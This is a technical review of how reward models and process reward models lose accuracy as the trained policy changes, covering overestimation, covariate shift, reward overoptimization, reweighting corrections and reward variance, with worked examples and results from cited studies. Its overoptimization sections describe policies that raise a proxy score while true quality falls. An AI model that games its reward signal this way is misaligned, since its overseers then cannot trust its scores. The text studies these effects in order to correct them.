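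On MATH500, the original error fell steadily as the policies got stronger, as one would expect if the scores reflected a strong solver. Overestimates made up 71 to 92 percent of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96 percent on the AIME. But on the AIME, the weakest policy had the smallest error. Each policy wrote its own partial solutions, so the text differed as well as the solver, and the weakest policy may have made mistakes that were easy to spot. Its error dropped to 0.003, but it solves fewer than 1 percent of AIME problems, so a constant prediction near zero would do almost as well.

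Some of the overestimation comes from a bias toward judging steps correct, which would raise any policy's scores, with or without a policy gap. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that this Qwen model correctly identified 95 percent of correct steps on another benchmark but only 31 percent of wrong ones. They attribute the bias to training data in which most steps are correct. In PRM800K, 73 percent of the steps are correct but only 14 percent of the full solutions are.

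### What an inflated score costs

Park and colleagues' clearest evidence of policy dependence comes from using the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Getting at least one success with probability C therefore takes

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, the weak solver needs 13 attempts to finish the half-finished proof. A score of 0.86 would suggest that three are enough, but three attempts would succeed only 66 percent of the time.

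In the experiment, the process reward model scored each question before any policy began to answer it, and the system used that score to decide how many solutions to sample, up to 64. With the original reward model, all six policies made about one attempt per MATH500 question. Each question got the same score for every policy because the question was the reward model's only input. The smallest Llama model solved 22.8 percent of the problems this way, compared with 47.6 percent when it always made 64 attempts and the process reward model picked one.

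With the cautious 10 percent quantile, the same Llama model used 64 percent of the full budget and solved 46.2 percent of the problems. The strongest Qwen policy used 23 percent of the budget and solved 83.7 percent, close to the 85.4 percent it reached with all 64 attempts.

The correction is specific to each policy, so a new policy needs new labels. Park and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of their 500 problems and eight continuations from every step. With 20 steps per solution, that is 640,000 continuations. Sampling this many is practical for a policy that will stay in use for months, but much less so for one that changes at every training update.

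### Lowering the scores without new labels

Qiao and colleagues tried to avoid collecting labels from the deployed policy. Their model, BayesianPRM, has 20 small prediction heads on one shared network. Another network weights the heads by how well each should predict success on the current partial solution. The model then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is the head's score, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts weight toward heads with low scores, and a smaller β₂ makes the shift stronger.

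Suppose three equally weighted heads give scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With the paper's setting of β₂ = 0.05, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.61. But if all three heads give 0.86, the result is 0.86, even when the deployed policy succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The adjustment depends on disagreement among the heads, and the adjusted score can never fall below the lowest head's score. Since all the heads learned from the same labeling policies, they could easily share a policy gap.

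The method still helped on four benchmarks with a policy of 8 billion parameters. Average squared error was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers by score gave an average accuracy of 56.5 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for the standard model and 54.3 percent for majority voting. Removing the downward adjustment lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

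Labels from the deployed policy helped even more. In a separate test, Qiao and colleagues relabeled a fifth of their data with the deployed policy and used the relabeled data to train the network that weights the heads. The average squared error fell to 0.123, compared with 0.167 for the quantile method of Park and colleagues with the same relabeled data.

### When the deployed policy is the stronger one

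When the deployed policy is stronger than the labeling policy, the policy gap is negative, and lowering the scores adds to the error. Suppose the weak solver labeled the half-finished proof and three heads give 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The adjustment lowers their average from 0.30 to 0.27, while the strong solver's true success rate is 0.90. The strong solver needs two attempts for a 99 percent chance of success, but the unadjusted score implies 13 and the adjusted score 15. Of the 13 extra attempts, 11 come from the policy gap and 2 from the adjustment.

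Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction goes in only one direction and works best when overestimates dominate. The best correction strength varied across their four benchmarks, and on one of them the weakest correction they tried gave the highest accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues argue for accepting some underestimation. Suppose an evaluator accepts or rejects complete solutions, and a system returns one of the accepted ones. Let p be the share of solutions that are right and α the share of wrong solutions that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts every right solution, the system's accuracy approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α) as the number of samples grows. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, that limit is 68 percent, and more sampling can't raise it. If the evaluator instead rejects some right solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the system's accuracy can approach 100 percent,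 because it only has to sample longer.

However, this argument assumes that the evaluator makes only one kind of mistake. If it accepts a fifth of the wrong solutions and rejects half of the right ones, Bayes' rule gives 0.15/(0.15 + 0.14), and the limit falls from 68 to 52 percent. Rejecting too many right solutions can therefore lower accuracy as well as slow the search. The harm is greater when the search drops low-scoring partial solutions, because the policy may never finish a good one.

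### Can one process reward model serve several policies?

A process reward model can be used to pick the best of several answers even if its success rates are wrong, because that requires only ranking them correctly. The ranking stays correct if the deployed policy's success rate always rises with the labeling policy's. Otherwise it can reverse, as it did for actions a and b when the policy changed in the two-action example.

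In Park and colleagues' results, choosing among 64 answers with the Qwen process reward model beat a single attempt on MATH500 for all six policies. So did choosing with Math-Shepherd, even though its labels came from a 7-billion-parameter completer from 2023 and some of the policies were much stronger. For R1-Qwen-7B, Math-Shepherd raised accuracy from 75.6 to 84.8 percent. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model that also checks whether steps are redundant, raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 22.6 to 29.0 percent but lowered R1-Llama-8B's from 67.3 to 53.0 percent. ReasonEval's scores were fairly well calibrated to begin with, so estimating success rates accurately on average doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

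Xie and colleagues' experiments suggest that labels closer to step correctness transfer better. The team used each process reward model to choose the best of eight answers, and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks. The model trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels changed a 3-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 59.8 to 60.4 percent, and a 14-billion-parameter policy's from 72.7 to 71.5 percent. With filtered and revised labels, the same design raised accuracy to 65.4 and 75.9 percent. But majority voting did about as well, at 66.3 and 75.8 percent.

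A process reward model can also lose its advantage over majority voting after it is used to train a policy. Before reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd's choice among 256 answers was right on 37.3 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 35.1 percent for majority voting. After reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd's choice was right on 41.1 percent and majority voting on 42.3 percent. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

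The completer's success rates can't be the whole explanation, because a second reward model also went from beating majority voting to trailing it. This model had learned only whether final answers were right, and it had played no part in that training run. A more likely common cause is that both models had learned from older models' solutions. On grade-school problems, both still beat majority voting.

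### Choosing the labeling policy on purpose

So far, the labeling policy has mostly been chosen for convenience. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) made it a deliberate design choice. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), it turned step scores into advantage-like measures of progress. A step earns credit for raising the chance that a policy called the prover will succeed, and the prover can differ from the policy being trained.

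The example below shows why the strongest available model may be a poor prover. Each prover makes eight attempts after a good step and eight after a bad one. The last column is the standard error of the measured gap.

| Prover | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Intermediate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
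| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and the very weak one fails after almost any, so noise hides the difference between the steps. Only the intermediate prover shows a gap large enough to see above the noise. This is also a reason not to use the policy in training as its own prover while it still fails nearly every time.

The prover must also rank actions in a way that suits the learner. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηA^μ), where A^μ is the action's advantage under the prover and η is small, and then rescales the probabilities. If the learner's later behavior stays the same, its expected return changes by about η times the covariance between A^μ and the learner's own advantages A^π. The update therefore raises the learner's expected return immediately if the prover ranks the actions as the learner's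 own values do, and lowers it if the prover ranks them in the opposite order.

The two-action example shows why that harm can be worth accepting. If the example's old policy is the learner and its new policy is the prover, action a has an advantage of −0.15 for the learner but +0.15 for the prover, and the covariance is −0.0225. The learner's return falls at first as it chooses a more often, but it also gets more practice at the second choice. If it learns to pick the good continuation more than half the time, a becomes the better action for the learner too. Otherwise, it has been trained to prefer the worse action.

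## Why does a reward model lose accuracy as the policy moves?

A preference reward model has the same target whichever policy is being trained, unless the human ratings depend on the policy. But the model learns that target from one policy's responses, and if it can't match people's preferences everywhere, it ends up most accurate on the responses that are common in its training data. When the policy begins to write other responses, the model still has the fit it learned from the old ones, although a different fit would predict people's preferences among the new ones more accurately.

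As the policy moves, the reward model's inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. More data can't restore the lost accuracy if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation everywhere.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let x be the length of a response in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be 4x − x². Quality rises until the response is 200 words long, then falls back to zero at 400 words. The reward model can only represent a straight line. If the first policy writes responses with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, the least-squares line is 3x + 1/6. In that range, its error is at most 1/6, and it ranks every pair of responses correctly.

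A policy that trains on this score learns to write longer responses, which improves quality until x = 2. After that the score keeps rising while quality falls, a pattern known as overoptimization. At x = 3.5 the line gives 10.7, but the true quality is 1.75. The best line for lengths between 3 and 4 is −3x + 12.2, which is again accurate to within 1/6. The slope has changed from +3 to −3, although the relationship between length and quality is the same. For lengths spread evenly between u and v, the best slope is 4 − (u + v), so it depends on how long the policy's responses are.

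Collecting more short responses wouldn't help, because 3x + 1/6 is already the exact best fit to them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general argument. Let L_π(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from policy π. Unlimited comparisons from the first policy π₁ lead to the parameters θ° that minimize L_π₁. For a later policy πᵢ, the best parameters are the θ* that minimize L_πᵢ. By definition,

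L_πᵢ(θ°) ≥ L_πᵢ(θ*),

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step, when πᵢ is still π₁. The policy's updates rely on θ°, so even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning, training may not reach the best policy.

### When the first policy stops mattering

If the reward model in the example could also use x², it could represent 4x − x² exactly. Noise-free scores at three different lengths would then determine the whole curve, regardless of which policy wrote the responses.

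*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for a broad range of statistical models. When the model class contains the true relation, an ordinary maximum likelihood fit to the old data is as good on the new data as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its expected error is proportional to Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the old and new data, which measure how precisely each kind of data determines the parameters.

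However, the trace can be very large. For the quadratic reward model with noisy scores, it is 3 when the old and new lengths both lie between 0 and 1, but about 15,000 when the new lengths instead lie between 3 and 4. Predicting the long responses as accurately as the short ones would take about 5,000 times as much data. So the dependence disappears only if the model class contains the true reward, the old responses cover the new ones reasonably well, and there is enough data.

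Researchers disagree about how close large networks come to meeting the first condition. Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, while *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that misspecification also occurs in very large and nonparametric models. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, found that many reward models still lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format changes. At least one of the conditions must fail in those cases, but the loss of accuracy alone doesn't show which.

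### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

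The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. In their setup, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early.

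*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the now usual explanation, that the policy drifts away from the responses the reward model was trained on. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, much as the straight line does.

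### Overrated answers without any drift

Some of the gap between score and quality would appear even if the policy never changed. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If we keep the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its score is 3.55 on average, but its quality is only 1.77, and the rest is error. A perfect evaluator would choose a response with a quality of 2.51 on average.

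The reward model is no less accurate than before. Choosing the highest score simply favors responses with large positive errors. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If X is the quality and Z the error, both with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score z is

z · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

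This always rises with z, so selection on normally distributed errors makes quality lag behind the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches responses unlike those in the training data. Their example also involves length, since longer answers may always be better in the training data but not beyond it. They note that errors with another distribution could also produce a fall, so a falling curve doesn't prove staleness.

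Grading a random sample of the current policy's responses can help separate the two effects. If the reward model has become less accurate on that sample, it is stale. If it is just as accurate there as before but overrates the top-scoring responses, the cause is selection. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because each update makes high-scoring responses more common, including the overrated ones, until even a random sample contains many of them.

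The remedies also differ. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model in k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score but leave the regressional part unchanged. Reducing that part requires a more accurate reward model or less selection.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how much selection alone can explain. In their theoretical model, the qualities of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and comparisons give information only about the responses they include. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

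σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how dataset size matters. Aouad and colleagues proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise a gain proportional to √log M by only 40 percent. All the responses came from one fixed policy, so the results cover selection among responses but not the drift that builds up in reinforcement learning.

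### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the drift without new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a prompt x with responses A and B, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(A|x) · πᵢ(B|x)] / [π₁(A|x) · π₁(B|x)].

The probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer A are the same under both policies, so they cancel. With these weights, the expected average loss on the old pairs equals the expected loss on pairs from the current policy.

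Reweighting old comparisons can correct the straight-line fit for a new policy, but the result may depend on very few of them. Suppose the first policy writes short responses (x between 0 and 1) 90 percent of the time and long ones (x between 3 and 4) 10 percent of the time, and a later policy does the reverse. The best line has a slope of +0.22 for the first policy and −0.22 for the later one. Reweighting the first policy's data can recover the second slope, but it gives a pair of long responses a weight of 81, a mixed pair a weight of 1, and a pair of short responses a weight of 1/81. Among 1,000 old comparisons, only about ten involve two long responses, and those ten make up 81 percent of the total weight.

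The error bound for the method reflects this cost. If θ̃ minimizes the weighted loss on N comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L_πᵢ(θ̃) − L_πᵢ(θ*) ≤ 4Wℜ_N + WC√((2/N) · ln(2/δ)).

Here W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss. The Rademacher complexity ℜ_N measures how well the model class can fit random noise in N examples. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, so the weighted fit approaches the best one for the current policy. But both are proportional to W and typically shrink as 1/√N, so if the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

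For language models, the weights become extreme. If the current policy is 5 percent more likely to write each token in a pair of 100-token responses, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. That turns 17,000 into 1.01, and a pair that the current policy is 10⁴³ times less likely to write gets a weight of about 0.9. This makes the weights much less noisy, but they no longer give an unbiased estimate of the loss on the current policy's responses.

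Reweighting can also lose its effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influence a deep network early on, but matter less and less once the network can classify all its training examples correctly. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang and Chatterji, 2021) traced this to logistic-type losses, which include the standard loss for reward models, and found that other losses restored the effect.

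### What the correction achieved

Ackermann and colleagues first tried OCRM with unflattened weights on a toy problem where the reward model had only four hidden units and the true reward had many peaks. Ordinary PPO stalled, while PPO with OCRM came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The policy trained on 100,000 samples before each retraining of the reward model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's output to a reference answer.

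| Task and policy | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. Two retrainings lengthened the smallest model's training from 549 to 653 minutes. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

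Part of this improvement comes from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. OCRM's penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6 percent of the time, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5 percent, and the full method 71.7 percent. The new penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. PPO with a weaker version of the original penalty also fell short of the full method, so the corrected reward model probably helps, but by much less than a reader would conclude from the table alone.

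Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the critic has to start over with each new reward model and is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples.

### Adapting to outputs that nobody has labeled

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the current policy's responses without labeling them. In its method, DIAL, a small extra network learns to tell the old labeled responses from the new unlabeled ones, using the reward model's internal representation of each. The reward model then adjusts this representation to make the two groups hard to tell apart, while it continues to learn preferences from the old labels. The hope is that whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones in the old group will do so in the new group too.

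Wu and Choudhury tested this during PPO with a 2-billion-parameter policy and 227 prompts. The policy should refuse some of these prompts, while others only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. True reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and ended higher on held-out prompts. They published these results as learning curves over three runs, so there is less evidence than for OCRM. Their other experiments change the type of text instead of the policy. In one, adapting a reward model from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese raised its average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 percent.

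To justify the method, they bound the error on the new responses by

new error ≤ old error + (K/2) · W₁,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. But the proof overlooks the possibility that similar pairs have different winners. If people prefer the longer response in one group and the shorter in the other, W₁ can be close to zero while the reward model ranks every new pair incorrectly.

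The length example has this ambiguity. Adding 3 aligns lengths 0 to 1 with lengths 3 to 4, so that 0.2 corresponds to 3.2. Reflecting them around 2 also aligns them, but 0.2 then corresponds to 3.8. Both alignments make the groups indistinguishable. Reflection gives the right quality for every long response, while adding 3 reverses every ranking, and we can't tell from unlabeled responses which alignment is correct. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can find such shortcuts and suggest more varied data as a partial remedy.

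*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal activations so that its scores can adjust as the policy changes.

### A judge that stayed accurate

Drift doesn't always make an evaluator worse. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. Without seeing the solution, the judge estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labeled responses from other models, then froze it and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

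The judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.074 on 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during training. The average difference was 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model in the usual way. The gap between reward and correctness stayed stable over 100 training steps. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent when it trained with the answer key.

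These conditions were favorable because each answer was either right or wrong, the judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, and the run lasted only 100 steps. The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems that the policy had mostly failed before. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the effect of new prompts from that of a new policy, and the judge's overconfidence here looks more like an effect of the prompts. Training with the judge still helped. The policy reached 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent when trained with the answer key, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

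## Why can an accurate reward model teach one policy and fail with another?

A reward model can rank all of a policy's responses correctly and still barely improve it. Ranking depends only on which response scores higher, but the size of a policy update also depends on how far apart the scores are. Two policies produce different responses to the same prompt, so the same reward model can give one policy's responses very different scores and the other's nearly equal ones.

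Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, treat these as two separate properties. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance measures how widely the scores r spread over the responses that a policy π tends to write to a prompt x:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²], with y and y′ drawn independently from π.

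Reward variance is closer to the signal, and the problem is having too little of it, unlike the variance of a gradient estimate, which is noise.

Suppose one policy splits its responses to a prompt evenly between two that score 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a reward variance of 0.16. Another policy splits its responses evenly between two that score 0.85 and 0.90, which gives a variance of 0.000625. If the higher-scoring response is the better one in both cases, the reward model is perfectly accurate for both policies, but the first policy's reward variance is 256 times the second's.

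### A lower limit on training time

Let t be the training time a policy needs to raise its expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. Razin and colleagues prove that

t ≥ C · (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound holds for gains in any reward, including the true one. Low reward variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

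If every training prompt looked like the example, the variance term would be 256^(1/3), or about 6.3, times larger for the second policy. The real slowdown can be much worse than the bound. If each policy has only one adjustable parameter, which sets the odds between the two responses, the second policy takes about 530 times as long to raise its average score by 0.02. Its push toward the better response is 16 times weaker at the start, and it has to write that response 90 percent of the time, while the first policy needs only 52.5 percent.

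The second policy may improve slowly even when the reward model is working well. If the policy's responses really are worth 0.85 and 0.90, there is little left to gain. The reward model fails to teach the policy when the responses differ a lot in true quality but get nearly the same score.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few samples. Under the theorem, low variance guarantees slow learning, but high variance doesn't guarantee good learning, because a reward model that assigns scores at random can also have high variance.

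### Two policies that need different reward models

Razin and colleagues prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent responses to a prompt. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. A policy that writes A fairly often but almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model. With the second, nearly everything it writes scores −1, and learning can take arbitrarily long. The result is reversed for a policy that writes B fairly often but almost never writes A. All the starting policies in the proof have the same expected true reward, so their initial quality doesn't explain the difference.

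A related theorem shows that, for a single policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misorders nearly every pair of responses can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest. In best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the gaps between scores don't affect which response ranks first.

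Both theorems apply to tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Unlike a neural network, such a policy can't apply what it learns about one response to similar ones. The reward models in the proofs are also contrived, so the theorems show what can happen but not how often it does.

### How often the best reward model changes

To find out, Razin and colleagues trained six small language models with each of four public reward models, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They used the RLOO training algorithm, which resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs. The numbers in the column headings are the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark.

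| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

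RM-Tulu gave the largest gain for the 1B Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and the smallest for Meta's own Instruct version of the same model. Both differences are larger than the variation between runs. The evidence is weaker for the other policies. The four reward models are practically tied on the 3B Instruct model, and the one with the highest RewardBench score was the best choice for four of the six policies. Picking it every time would have been a reasonable default, though it would have lost 13 to 16 percent of the possible gain on the other two.

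RM-Gemma shows why high reward variance isn't enough to raise the true reward much. It had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most each time. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and little of that rise carried over to the true reward.

In a more controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, varying the share of training comparisons that came from the policy's own responses. Raising that share from 0 to 100 percent increased the reward variance from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracy on the policy's responses from 59 to 66 percent, but reduced accuracy on other models' responses from 76 to 63 percent. A benchmark built from other models' responses would therefore have favored the reward model with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on this policy's responses.

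They also shrank ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which left every ranking intact. Training with this perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Even the unmodified ArmoRM raised it more slowly at first than some of its imperfect imitations, though the imitations leveled off sooner.

Across these reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. In variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41. Averaging variance with accuracy usually predicted the gain better, but each correlation was calculated from a handful of reward models.

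### Mistakes that help

The policy also affects whether a wrong score does harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze which responses gain probability during training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case, the pull toward a response is its probability times its advantage.

Suppose a policy writes a bad response (true reward 0) 60 percent of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 39 percent of the time, and an excellent one (1) 1 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.205. Training pulls the policy toward each above-average response in proportion to the response's probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008 for the excellent one, so the policy settles on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a 0,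 only the excellent one has a positive pull, so the mistake helps even though it cuts the reward variance from 0.065 to 0.010. The same mistake would hardly matter for a policy that almost never writes the mediocre response.

Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that weight each misranking by its expected harm to a given policy. These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes weak. The theory behind the measures covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified kind of policy.

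### Does dividing by the spread solve the problem?

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation seems to remove the difficulty. In the two-policy example, a pair scoring 0.1 and 0.9 becomes −1 and +1, and so does a pair scoring 0.85 and 0.90. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) justifies this step as evening out the size of the advantages across prompts and making training more stable.

A learned reward model's scores contain errors, and the division enlarges those too. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model then almost never reverses the pair at 0.1 and 0.9, but it reverses the pair at 0.85 and 0.90 about 24 percent of the time. After division, a reversed pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction as hard as a correct pair pushes it in the right one. The policy still improves on average, and faster than it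 would without the division. With a gap of only 0.005, however, 47 percent of pairs are reversed and every update is still full size, so nearly all of the movement is noise.

Consistent with this, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a Bradley–Terry-style reward model supplied the scores. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem either. Razin and colleagues point out that this also amplifies noise, and in their preliminary tests it didn't change the overall pattern.

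The best reward model also depended on the policy when Razin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GRPO. GRM-Llama gave the smallest gain for the 1B Pythia model (0.067, compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma) and the largest for the 1B Llama Instruct model.

Dr. GRPO avoids dividing by the spread, and DAPO changes which groups of responses contribute to the update (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts for language-model agents into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task shrank along with the variance, while the gradients from the KL penalty and from a term that encourages varied output stayed the same. On low-variance prompts, the policy therefore mostly follows these two terms, which have nothing to do with the prompt. Training only on the prompts with the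 highest variance improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. Filtering protects the policy from uninformative updates, but it can't teach the policy anything about the prompts it leaves out. For those prompts, the reward model has to separate the policy's responses better, which is a reason to retrain it even while its rankings are still right.

### Choosing a reward model from a leaderboard

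Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses and produce a single ranking. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, were the first to check such a benchmark against what people thought of the trained policies. They used nine top reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes from users in blind comparisons of the copies' answers. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how the copies ranked in these votes, and the benchmark's overall correlation with that ranking reached 77 percent. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it.

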